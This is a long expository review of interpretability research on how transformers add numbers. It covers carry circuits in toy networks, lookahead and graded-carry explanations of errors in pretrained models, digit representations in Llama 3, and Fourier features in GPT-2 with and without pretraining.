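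Ablation linked individual nodes to particular answer digits. In one five-digit network, removing a head at the last digit of the question caused errors in the four leading digits of the answer but not in the tens or units digits. Under the algorithm, this would be expected if the node held the carry out of the tens column, because only the digits further left depend on that carry.

Such results also show that this network, unlike the one-layer network, starts work before the equals sign. It classifies the hundreds column as soon as it has read the hundreds digit of the second number, and the tens column one token later. In the researchers' step-by-step reconstruction, it begins to combine carries when it reads the last digit of the question. Their later patching tests, on worked examples, suggest that the second layer resolves each carry only at the position where the network predicts the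 answer digit that needs it.

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the nodes on their map were enough to do the addition. The map includes 48 of the 152 nodes in a five-digit addition network. The network kept 94 percent of its accuracy when the researchers replaced the outputs of the other 104 nodes with averages, and 62 percent when they replaced them with outputs from other sums. Keeping randomly chosen sets of nodes instead preserved none of the accuracy.

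These numbers are strong evidence that the map includes the right nodes, but the gap between 94 and 62 percent means that those nodes still use some input from the rest of the network. Otherwise, they would be equally accurate with either replacement. An average contains no information about any particular sum, whereas outputs from another sum can contain misleading digits and carries.

The MLP is again the least certain part of the account. Quirke and colleagues propose that it stores TriAdd as a small lookup table, with nine combinations of two three-valued carries. Ablation showed that the MLP is necessary, but their tools for reading attention head outputs did not extend to it. Researchers have since reported features that behave like a lookup table in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. The small networks could still combine digits differently. SA is addition mod 10, so an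 MLP might in principle compute it with waves, as the network trained on addition mod 113 does.

### Redundant, leftover and shared components

The networks that run this algorithm are less tidy than the algorithm itself. In one six-digit addition network, the nodes that compute ST handle the columns in a seemingly random order. The network computes ST for the tens column twice, although once would be enough. Two heads together compute each digit sum. The network also computes a simpler two-valued carry for most columns, which the algorithm does not require.

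Some of this clutter may be left over from earlier in training. Patching showed that when the five-digit network produces the hundreds digit of the answer, it recomputes the carry from the two tens digits, even though it has already resolved that carry. It uses the resolved carry only when the two values differ. Quirke and colleagues think the network first learned the simple carry, which is enough for about 90 percent accuracy, and later added the resolved carry as a correction.

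Redundancy is also why the researchers' map left out the heads that deliver the borrow. In networks that add and subtract, keeping only the mapped nodes harmed addition much less than subtraction. Subtraction recovered when the researchers restored a small group of these heads in the last layer.

The mixed networks also readily reused addition circuits for subtraction. In 14 cases, Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an accurate addition network into a new network, usually a larger one, and trained it mostly on subtraction, with 20 percent addition. One of these networks used 96 nodes, including 48 from the addition network. Of those 48, it used 42 (88 percent) for addition, 40 (83 percent) for subtraction with a positive answer and 29 (60 percent) for subtraction with a negative answer.

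Many nodes therefore perform two or three tasks. Those that originally added two digits came to subtract them as well, probably because both tasks map each of 100 possible digit pairs to one of ten results. Attempts to protect the copied circuit reduced accuracy. When the researchers reset the copied heads and MLPs to their original weights every 100 training steps, the network made 3,120 subtraction errors in a million.

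It is less clear how a mixed network chooses between the possible results. Some heads attend to the plus or minus sign in the question and to the sign of the answer, which the network writes first. The researchers looked for a simple internal signal that switches between addition and subtraction, but found that the selection was spread over many dimensions.

One mixed network predicts the sign of the answer partly from the first digit of the question, starting at the first token. A number that starts with 8 or 9 is likely to be the larger of the two, so the result of a subtraction is more likely to be positive. This prediction is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

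### How much the training set-up contributed

Quirke and colleagues enriched the training data with edge cases, used one token per digit and kept the format fixed. These conditions favour a clean result, but the evidence on how much each one mattered is stronger for some than for others.

Enriched data alone did not produce accurate carrying, since Quirke and Barez had already made cascades more common for the one-layer network. Enrichment also does not explain why networks work column by column. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit sums of uniformly random digits, and it too had separate heads for digit sums and carries. Its error on cascades stayed noisy, which they attribute to each head concentrating on only three adjacent digits.

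Quirke and colleagues report no two-layer network trained on unaltered sums, so it is unknown whether one would learn to resolve long cascades without enrichment. It would have few examples of them to learn from. In five-digit sums of random digits, a carry from the units passes through all the other columns about once in 22,000 sums. In 13-digit sums, this happens about once in two trillion, and the 13-digit addition network was trained on only 3.2 million sums. Without enrichment, that network might still have generalized from shorter cascades.

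The rarity of long cascades also means that a network can have a low error rate without handling them correctly. On random 13-digit sums, a network that failed whenever a carry passed through six or more columns would make only about three errors in a million. The hand-made edge cases that Quirke and colleagues added to their tests are therefore better evidence of an exact algorithm than the error rate is.

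The digits are less independent in other tasks. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers with 10.6 million parameters to add four numbers below 1,000, again with uniformly random numbers and one token per digit. These networks learned the leading digit of the answer first and the units digit last, whereas the two-number networks of Quirke and Barez and of Qiu and colleagues learned the units digit early.

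Zhao and colleagues trace this order to correlations in the data. The hundreds digit of any one of the four numbers is correlated with the thousands digit of the answer, but the lower digits become informative only once the network can account for carries. When they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the networks also failed to learn the lower digits.

Even writing the answer backwards, which lets a network handle carries from right to left, did not change the order of learning, and it slowed training overall. The researchers measured only outputs, so the finished networks may still use something like SA and ST. With four numbers, the units column has 10,000 possible combinations of digits, compared with 100 for two numbers, which may be why the networks did not learn it early.

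The number of combinations is also the main reason to expect digit tokens to matter. They divide the sum into columns in advance, and each column has only 100 possible pairs of digits, so a network can memorize what to do with each pair. With three-digit tokens like Llama 3's, each column would have a million possible pairs. The three-valued carry would still work, with two tokens that add up to 999 counting as uncertain, but its lookup table would be 10,000 times larger.

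The fixed format also means that a node can specialize in one column. Quirke and colleagues padded all numbers to the same length, so the tens digits, for example, were always at the same two positions. The rule for adding a column is the same wherever the column stands, but according to *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), absolute position embeddings, which mark each token's place in the input, do not capture this regularity. A pretrained language model has to add numbers of varying lengths that can appear anywhere in a text.

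Small changes in format can also determine whether a network learns to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that adding separators to the format made carries learnable for small transformers multiplying four-digit numbers. That experiment also used training data skewed to cover every possible number of carries, much as Quirke and colleagues enriched theirs.

Digit tokens and a fixed format do not guarantee an orderly network, though. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two four-layer networks trained on two-digit sums, one of them with a penalty that discourages each token from attending to many others. In the network trained with the penalty, the first layer matched each answer digit with its column, and the second computed the carry where necessary. The standard network showed no such clear pattern, and the paper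 attributes the difference to the penalty.

The neat assignment of one task to each attention head also comes partly from researchers' choices, although the division of the work into digit sums and carries does not. Quirke and Barez could train their one-layer network with two, three or four heads, and picked three because the attention patterns were easiest to interpret. With two heads, a single head performed several tasks, and with four, two heads seemed to share one task. Qiu and colleagues chose their number of heads for the same reason.

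Some small transformers add poorly. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes models about the same size as Quirke and colleagues' networks, trained first on Wikipedia text and then for 5,000 steps on arithmetic. They got between 4 and 60 percent of additions right, depending on their architecture. The format and the amount of arithmetic training also differed, so the gap in accuracy with Quirke and colleagues' networks cannot be attributed to the Wikipedia text.

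High accuracy does not require this algorithm either. In 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos set a challenge to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. The smallest trained entry on the leaderboard has one layer and 62 parameters, and got all 10,000 test sums right. The rules allow entrants to reverse the digits, which makes carrying easier. One entry with 36 hand-set parameters weights each digit by its place value, so a digit counts ten times as much as the one to its right. This shows that a transformer can represent another exact method, but not that training would produce it.

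Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models use this algorithm. A large language model that did would need components that distinguish columns adding up to 9 from columns adding up to less, even though neither kind produces a carry by itself. To find such components, researchers need test sums in which a carry arrives at a column adding up to 9, and a set of sums chosen to avoid carrying contains none.

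## The search for the carry circuit in pretrained models

In 2024, Kruthoff worked out how small two-layer networks carry digits in addition, then looked for the same parts in three language models with 7 billion parameters each and found a partial match. Researchers have since shown that pretrained models handle numbers column by column, but that several of them often lose a carry that has to pass through a 9.

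### Carrying in two-layer networks

Kruthoff's networks add two numbers whose sum is below 1,000, with one token per digit. Every token can attend to every other. The question is followed by three equals signs, where the network fills in all three answer digits at once, whereas a language model writes its answer from left to right. Kruthoff trained six networks from different random weights on 30 percent of the 500,500 possible problems, and all six learned to add without errors.

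In the first layer, each digit attends to the digit in the same column of the other number. On a grid showing which token attends to which, this forms a diagonal line of steps that Kruthoff calls a staircase. The head copies in the other digit's vector and the residual stream adds it to the vector already there, so the layer in effect adds the two digits. When Kruthoff removed what the stream already held, accuracy fell to 13 percent. After this layer, the activations separate columns that sum to 10 or more from the rest, and columns that sum to 9 form their own group. Quirke and colleagues describe a three-valued carry that makes the same distinction.

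In the second layer, a "decision head" supplies each answer digit with information about the column to its right. When Kruthoff ablated this head, the digits that needed a carry stayed correct, but many of the others came out one too high. In sums without carries, 48 percent of the hundreds digits and 69 percent of the tens digits were one too high.

The last MLP layer then adds the carry. Without this layer, the networks still got 89 to 99 percent of the digits right where no carry was due, but at most 14 percent where one was due. Every wrong digit in the places that needed a carry was exactly one too low. In one network, ablating about 86 of the layer's 128 neurons stopped all carrying without affecting anything else.

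Small networks that write the answer from left to right worked the same way. But in three-layer networks, ablating any single head in the later layers had little effect, so the decision about where to carry apparently involved several heads. A language model with dozens of layers could spread that decision across many more. The sums were also short. In a three-digit sum below 1,000, a carry can cascade through at most one column, as in 246 + 155 = 401.

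### The same parts in three language models

Kruthoff tested three models on 1,000 sums of two four-digit numbers: Alpaca 7B, an instruction-following version of the first Llama; Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics; and Zephyr 7B, which builds on Mistral 7B. All three use one token per digit, as the toy networks do. Alpaca inherits this from the first Llama, and Zephyr inherits it from Mistral. The staircases that Kruthoff found in Llemma run from digit to digit, which is consistent with one token per digit.

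| Model | Accuracy | Heads with a full or partial staircase | Accuracy after ablating two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 33% | 164 | 17% |
| Llemma 7B | 87% | 190 | 30% |
| Zephyr 7B | 85% | 239 | 34% or 35%, for two different pairs |

After the ablation, the models still wrote answers in their usual form, so it had damaged their arithmetic and not their language in general. Llemma's activations also resembled those of the toy networks. From about layer 15, its activations separated columns that add up to 10 or more from the others, and in later layers they separated answer digits that needed a carry from those that did not.

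Kruthoff calls this evidence only "suggestive". A large model has many ways to move information between tokens, so Kruthoff expected to find no more than parts of the algorithm. The tests were also weaker than those on the toy networks. They show that the two heads matter for addition, but not for carrying specifically, because Kruthoff reports overall accuracy but not whether the wrong digits were off by one. The heads correspond more to the toy networks' first layer, which brings the digits of a column together, than to the decision head. Kruthoff did not test whether a particular MLP layer adds the carry, and the grouping of Llemma's activations shows only that they contain the information.

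The way the heads were chosen also made a large drop in accuracy more likely. Kruthoff listed the eight heads that most often showed a staircase, ablated the most frequent pair, and tried other pairs if accuracy did not change. A comparison with randomly chosen pairs would have shown how unusual the resulting drops were.

Even before the ablation, errors in carrying accounted for 64 percent of Llemma's mistakes and 74 percent of Zephyr's. Wang, Yu and Ming (2024) reported in *Is Transformer a Stochastic Parrot?* that attention moves carries and digits in fixed patterns, but that most of the model's reasoning about sums rests on statistical patterns.

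### How far ahead the models look for a carry

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed a simple rule that would explain such mistakes. To add 147 and 255, a model with one token per digit has to write the hundreds digit of the answer first. According to the rule, it looks only one column ahead, at the tens, which determine the carry unless they add up to 9. Here 4 + 5 = 9, so the model has to guess between 3 and 4.

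To test this, the researchers gave four models 100 sums of each of five kinds. The table shows how often the first digit of the answer was right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
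| Tens add up to 9, carry arrives | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry arrives | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% | 100% |

The three models with digit tokens made nearly all their mistakes on problems where the tens digits add up to 9. Llama 3, which writes a three-digit answer as one token, made none on those problems.

The one-layer toy network of Quirke and Barez has a similar weakness, but it takes one more column into account and fails only when a carry has to pass through a second 9. A model that followed the one-digit rule would fail at the first 9. The causes must also differ, because the language models have dozens of layers, so a lack of depth does not explain their errors.

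But the table does not quite support the rule. A model that ignored the units could not tell the last two kinds of sum apart, so it would average about 50 percent over the two no matter how it guessed. Gemma 2 2B averaged 72 percent, Mistral 74 percent and Gemma 2 9B 87 percent, so these models must use some information about the units.

The researchers' main argument for the rule is that it predicts the models' overall accuracy. They calculate that it would get 97.4 percent of first digits right, and in an earlier version of *The Lookahead Limitation* they note that Gemma 7B reached 97.1 percent. But the calculation treats every column sum from 0 to 18 as equally likely. Two random digits have a 10 percent chance of adding up to 9, so the rule would actually get about 95 percent right. In the later version, Gemma 2 2B reached 92.2 percent and Mistral 94.0, which is compatible with the rule,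 but Gemma 2 9B reached 98.8 percent, which is higher than the rule allows.

Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the digits of the answer from the models' activations just before the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma 2, the probes recovered the units digit in fewer than 24 percent of cases, which they take as evidence that these models ignore the units. But a model needs to track only whether the units produce a carry, and the units digit of the answer doesn't show this, since a final 2 can come from 1 + 1, which produces no carry, or from 7 + 5, which does.

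The rule is a better guide, though still a rough one, to sums of more than two numbers. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, and many more column sums leave it uncertain. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for example, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3 depending on the units. The predicted accuracy for the first digit falls to 88 percent for four numbers and 54 percent for eleven. The accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma 2 models was close to these predictions, but fell below them for the longest sums.

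Llama 3 needs a different test because it writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it does not have to account for a carry from a later token. With six-digit numbers, it writes the answer as two tokens, and the first can depend on a carry from the second. Llama 3 70B got the thousands digit right in 79 percent of sums without carries, 67 percent of sums with a carry from the hundreds, and 48 percent of sums where a carry from the tens had to pass through a 9 in the hundreds. The 8B model showed the same pattern. But the 70B model was unreliable on all these sums, and the test did not include sums with a 9 in the hundreds and no carry, so the pattern could come from either a limited lookahead or a tendency not to carry in uncertain cases.

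The result still suggests that Llama 3 does not treat each token as a single large digit. The right-hand tokens add up to 1,156 in 111,721 + 111,435 and to 1,016 in 111,382 + 111,634. If the model treated each token as one digit, both sums would involve an ordinary carry and should be equally easy. The second kind was harder, either because the model works with the digits inside the tokens or because it estimates the size of the sum and 1,016 is close to 1,000, the threshold for a carry.

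### A discrete carry or a graded one

The estimate is the basis of a rival explanation. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, argue that language models represent the carry as a graded quantity, which they round down at the end. They call it the carry potential, Φ. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, then

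Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the true carry is the whole-number part of Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1.

A small error in estimating Φ does no harm when Φ is 1.51, but when Φ is 1.01 or 0.98 it can easily put the estimate on the wrong side of 1. Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model that reads each digit as a separate token, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The error rate peaked where Φ was close to a whole number and was lowest halfway between whole numbers. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 gave the best fit. At the answer digit they examined most closely, 93 percent of the mistakes were off by one. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern.

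This account can explain why the models in the lookahead test did better than guessing. For the hundreds column, Φ is 1.01 in 246 + 155 and 0.98 in 256 + 142, but 1.15 in 252 + 163, which is further from 1, so noise is less likely to cause an error. With random digits and noise of 0.05, a model would get about 69 percent of first digits right where a carry passes through a 9 and 76 percent where there is a 9 but no carry. Gemma 2 2B got 68 and 75 percent. The noise level comes from another model and longer sums, so the close match is partly luck, but a noisy estimate fits these results better than a strict one-digit limit.

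The error curve alone does not prove that the carry is graded, because a model with discrete carry states that often missed distant carries would also fail mostly near whole numbers. Wen and colleagues therefore pushed the final-layer activations along the direction from the average state for "answer 4, carry 1" to the average state for "answer 5, carry 2". In their four examples, sums near the threshold changed their answer after a smaller push than sums far from it. But this direction also runs from answer 4 to answer 5, so the push would change the output even if the direction had nothing to do with carrying.

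Wen and colleagues also compared the language models with two of the toy addition networks of Quirke and colleagues, one partly trained and one fully trained. In the partly trained network, the activations for neighbouring digits overlapped and errors peaked near whole numbers, as in the language models. In the fully trained network, the digits formed more isolated clusters. A graded carry may therefore be a stage in learning an exact one, a stage that the language models they studied have not passed. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* suggests that this is because the training data of large pretrained models never forced them to learn a systematic carry. Neither paper tests this by training a language model on more carries.

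### Separate digits inside a three-digit token

The toy networks unsurprisingly add column by column, since they receive numbers as separate digits. Llama 3 receives 375 as a single token that doesn't show which digits it contains, but the model still learns to represent the digits separately.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time. They trained a probe for each digit, which mapped the activations to a point on a circle with ten marks. On numbers left out of training, the probes got every digit right 91 percent of the time for Llama 3 and 92 percent for Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Levy and Geva repeated this with digits in other bases from 2 to 14. Base 5 reached 67 and 72 percent, and no other base exceeded 16 percent.

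A probe that had to read the whole number from one circle with 2,000 marks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time. This is much harder because neighbouring marks are 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on a circle with ten marks. The models could still represent a number's approximate size, which a graded carry would require.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 uses these digits by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotating the circle for one digit by half a turn at layer 3. Rotating the circle for the tens digit should change the 7 to 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Replacing the number with a random one would produce the intended answer 0.1 percent of the time. The digit circles therefore influence the answer, but the model may also hold the number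 in another form or have passed it on before layer 3.

Llama 3's mistakes suggest the same thing. When it added between four and eight numbers, about 80 percent of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, which was often not the units digit.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues showed that Llama 3 8B also computes the answer's digits partly separately. They scored each MLP neuron by how well its activity distinguishes the pairs of digits in one column, then grouped the neurons that scored above a cut-off for that column. A neuron in the units group, for example, should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, which both have 7 + 1 in the units. About 60 percent of the neurons in the relevant layers belonged to at least one group, so these circuits are not small. With a stricter cut-off, the groups for different columns shared almost no neurons.

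Replacing one group's activity with its activity from another sum changed only the intended digit in 51 percent of cases for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 69 percent for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were between 15 and 34 percent. The groups therefore partly control their own digits, but other parts of the model also contribute, especially in the larger model.

These groups do not seem to pass on carries in Llama 3 8B. The researchers copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. If the group included the carry, the answer should become 582. Most of the change was towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. Copying the tens group gave a similar result.

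Gemma 2 9B behaved differently. *The Lookahead Limitation* copied its tens group from 347 + 482 = 829 into the same sum, just before the model wrote the first digit. Over 200 such swaps, the probability of 5, the correct hundreds digit, fell by an average of 50 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 49. Tokenization may explain the difference, since at that point Gemma 2 needs the tens only for the carry, whereas Llama 3 must also produce the tens digit.

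Addition and subtraction have few of these neurons in common in Llama 3 8B. Of the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, the two operations shared on average 19 percent for the units, 9 percent for the tens and 20 percent for the hundreds. Two random sets of 100 would share no more than two or three neurons. The toy networks that add and subtract appear to do the opposite, as they used most of their inherited addition nodes for both operations.

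The two measurements are not comparable, though. Quirke and colleagues counted whole attention heads and MLP layers at one token position, and tested by ablation whether each operation needs them. An MLP layer would count as shared even if addition and subtraction used different neurons within it. The Llama 3 figures concern individual neurons, selected by how their activity varies rather than by ablation, and exclude attention heads. Oddly, in layer 16 of Llama 3, the two operations share 14 of their top 100 neurons and still only 14 of their top 1,000, which is fewer than two random sets of that size would share.

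### The parts found so far

The division into columns is the best-supported part of the toy account. Pretrained models represent and partly compute the digits separately, even when their tokens do not require it, and intervening on these separate representations and computations changes the answers. Some models also have attention heads that link the digits of a column, and they add less accurately when those heads are removed. The evidence for a component that passes on an ordinary carry is good in one model, Gemma 2 9B.

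None of these experiments has found the separate state for columns that add up to 9 or the step that resolves it, which together make the toy algorithm exact. The swaps in Gemma 2 9B compared sums with a carry and sums without one, so they could not reveal a third state. Llama 3 8B must have some way to handle columns that add up to 9 within a token, because it got the first digit right in all 200 test sums with a 9 in the tens. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found that linear probes can read the carry from each column almost perfectly by layer 19 of the instruction-tuned version of this model. But probes could also read the sum by that layer, so the model may not use the carries to compute it.

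## GPT-2 on the same addition task with and without pretraining

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL twice on the same addition questions, once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones. This comparison avoids most of the differences that usually separate toy networks from language models. The pretrained version became more accurate and used a different method to add, and they conclude that pretraining is "crucial" for that method.

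### The questions

The questions cover pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 260, so each number and each sum fits in one token. Every pair appears in one of five templates, such as "Put together 15 and 93." or "What is the sum of 15 and 93?" Zhou and colleagues used 27,400 questions for training, 3,420 for validation and 3,420 for testing. The total is close to 34,191, the number of pairs when 15 + 93 and 93 + 15 count as one, so the model probably did not see the test sums in reverse order during training.

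The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model, meaning they trained it further on addition, for 50 passes over the training questions. It then answered 99.74 percent of the test questions correctly, making about nine mistakes.

### From 15 and 93 to 108

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's top prediction after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, this prediction was rarely the correct number but often within 10 of it, and later layers corrected it.

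They then applied the unembedding matrix to the output of each attention and MLP part separately. Some parts raised the scores of all numbers near the answer, which the researchers call approximation. Others raised the scores of all numbers with the same residue as the answer, which they call classification. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers, the attention part of layer 40 favoured numbers with the right residues mod 5 and mod 10, and the MLP in layer 45 favoured numbers that end in 8.

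Over the whole test set, the scores from the last 15 layers had strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2.5 repeats every five numbers, so it also encodes the residue mod 5. The MLPs also produced strong long-period waves, but the attention modules did not.

Suppose four equally weighted waves, with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, all peak at 108. Their sum is 4 at 108, −0.69 at 107 and 109, and at most 0.81 at any number that does not end in 8. But the sum is also 4 at every other number ending in 8, such as 98 and 118. The waves with long periods are needed only to rule out those numbers, so they can be fairly imprecise. In the model itself, the five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to single out 108.

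The researchers also kept just one wave in the output of every layer. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answer was correctly odd or even in 99.59 percent of cases. With only the period-520 wave, about 97 percent of its answers were wrong, but they were distributed in a bell curve around the right ones.

Each of GPT-2-XL's main periods fits a whole number of times into 10, as one would expect of a model trained on text with decimal numbers. The network trained on addition mod 113, by contrast, used frequencies that arose by chance. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication instead of addition, another period appeared at about 3.3, which fits into 10 three times.

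These findings describe how the answer forms in the later layers, but they don't explain how the model combines 15 and 93. In toy networks, that step distinguishes the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

### Removing high or low frequencies

Strong waves in a layer's output do not prove that the model needs them, so Zhou and colleagues filtered them out. For each output x, they looked for the vector y closest to it whose scores for the numbers contain none of the unwanted waves:

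minimize ‖x − y‖² subject to B·F·W·y = 0

Here W is the part of the unembedding matrix that scores numbers, F splits those scores into waves, and B picks out the waves to delete. The researchers counted the 50th wave and above as high-frequency. The 50th wave has a period of 10.4, so all the waves whose periods carry residues count as high-frequency. Without any filter, accuracy was 99.74 percent.

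| Layer parts filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 5.94% | 27.08% |
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP only | 35.89% | 98.10% |

The mistakes changed as the account predicts. Removing low frequencies from the MLPs led to wrong answers that were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still correct. When high frequencies were removed from attention, every wrong answer was within 6 of the right one.

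Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly approximate and attention mainly classifies. The table supports this for approximation, since removing low frequencies did serious damage in the MLPs and almost none in attention. The division is less clear for classification. Removing high frequencies from attention alone lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, and from the MLPs alone by less than 2, but removing them from both lowered it by 73. The MLPs must therefore supply much of the residue information when attention does not, so ablating the MLPs alone greatly understates their role in classification.

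The two columns are harder to compare, because the high-frequency filter deletes at least four times as many directions as the low-frequency one. Zhou and colleagues do not report the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. They also removed all high frequencies together, so the experiment does not show that the four main periods matter and the others do not. Nanda and colleagues did test that distinction in their toy network.

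The evidence from other language models is weaker. GPT-J and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, showed the same peaks when the researchers gave them four solved examples before each question. 93 percent of GPT-J's mistakes and 73 percent of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10. The researchers could not inspect the activations of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or Google's PaLM 2, but all of the OpenAI models' mistakes and 87 percent of PaLM 2's were also off by a multiple of 10. The researchers take these mistakes as a sign that the models use Fourier features. But a missed carry from the units column also makes an answer wrong by 10, so a model that adds column by column could make the same mistakes.

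### The same networks without pretraining

For the comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights for 500 passes, ten times as many as in fine-tuning. They also trained GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, for 700 passes. In one version of GPT-2-small, they inserted the pretrained embedding table, kept it frozen during training, and started all other weights at random.

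| Network | Starting point | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Pretrained weights | 99.74% |
| GPT-2-XL | Random weights | 94.44% |
| GPT-2-small | Random weights | 53.95% |
| GPT-2-small | Random weights, frozen pretrained embeddings | 100% |

GPT-2-XL trained from scratch had no Fourier peaks in its embedding table or layer outputs. All its answers were within 2 of the correct sum, and many of the wrong ones were off by 1. It apparently learned to estimate the size of the sum but not its residue.

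In the network trained from scratch, the MLP in layer 40 alone determined the answers, whereas the pretrained model approached its answers over many layers. Zhou and colleagues argue that this gradual approach shows that the pretrained model computes its sums, since a model that recalled them from memory would produce them in one step. The network trained from scratch is a counterexample, because it produced its answers in one step and still got 94 percent of unseen sums right, which it could not have done from memory.

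With the transplanted embeddings, GPT-2-small reached 100 percent accuracy on each of five random seeds and learned much faster than without them. Fourier peaks also reappeared in the outputs of most of its layers, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that the network had learned to use them.

The peaks are weaker evidence than the accuracy, though, because GPT-2 uses the same table to embed tokens and to score candidate answers. The pretrained table has strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, so multiplying it by even a random vector would tend to give scores with peaks at those periods. A frequency filter could show whether the network depends on the waves, but the researchers report filtering results only for the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL.

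### Why the toy addition networks did better

The networks trained from scratch are less exact here than the pretrained ones, which is surprising because Quirke and colleagues' best toy networks also started from random weights.

The training data explains part of this. Zhou and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 27,400 sums, chosen without regard to difficulty, rather than a constant supply of new sums with extra hard cases. They could not have generated many more, because only about 34,000 pairs of numbers exist within their limit of 260.

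Tokenization also matters. A network with digit tokens is trained on every pair of digits many times and can memorize the results. With whole-number tokens, a pair such as 15 and 93 occurs only once, in either training or testing. The network must learn the position of 93 on the number line from the roughly 210 training sums that contain it, and a small error in that position can change the answer from 108 to 107.

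A model trained from scratch on few sums, with each number as a single token, can still learn to add exactly. The one-layer network of Nanda and colleagues was trained this way, and it learned Fourier features and generalized almost perfectly. It needed weight decay to do so, and Zhou and colleagues do not say how much they used.

The task was different too. Sums mod 113 wrap around, so a network that only estimates size will often be far off. In ordinary addition, estimating size got GPT-2-XL to 94 percent, so it had less to gain from learning residues.

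### What the embedding transplant isolates

The two versions of GPT-2-small had the same architecture and trained on the same questions. The successful version took only its embedding table from pretraining, so a network can learn exact addition on this task without the pretrained attention and MLP weights. This comparison is stronger than the one between the two versions of GPT-2-XL, which differed in every starting weight and in learning rate.

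It is less certain which property of the table was responsible. The last digit is an obvious candidate, since probes can recover it from the table. But the table also contains information about size. When Zhou and colleagues sorted GPT-2's number embeddings into ten clusters, the numbers grouped by magnitude as well as by whether they were multiples of 10. One could separate the two properties by transplanting a table without the short-period waves, or one with only those waves.

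GPT-2-XL's mistakes suggest that it was missing the residues, because its estimates of magnitude were already close. GPT-2-small made eight times as many mistakes when trained from scratch, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how large those mistakes were, so it may have had trouble with magnitude too.

Freezing the embedding table could also have helped, because a network that can adjust its embeddings has more ways to memorize the training sums. The version without the transplant had to learn its own table. A control with a frozen table of random vectors would test this.

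*Convergent Evolution*, co-written by Zhou, comes closer to testing the role of residues. It compares a model pretrained on ordinary text with one pretrained on the same text but with every number replaced by a randomly drawn one. Both models had Fourier peaks in their embeddings, but probes could read residues only from the model trained on ordinary text. That model then learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster. It had also learned other things about numbers from the text, so its faster learning may not be due to residues alone.

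### Whether pretraining is crucial

Zhou and colleagues showed that pretraining made a large difference with their data and training settings, but this does not mean pretraining is necessary for learning Fourier features or for exact addition. Without pretraining, accuracy in their experiments ranged from 54 to 94 percent depending on network size, so 94 percent is unlikely to be the limit for other settings.

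*Convergent Evolution* provides direct counterexamples. Transformers with about 300 million parameters, trained from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, learned to add almost perfectly, and probes could read residues mod 2, 5 and 10 from their embeddings. Their training included no ordinary text, but they did have to add long numbers split into three-digit tokens.

When sums were short enough for single tokens, as in the GPT-2 experiments, the results depended on the random seed and on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. With one optimizer, a network suddenly generalized after a long delay for one seed and never generalized for another. Single-token addition evidently does not force a network to learn residues, so pretraining can determine whether it learns them.

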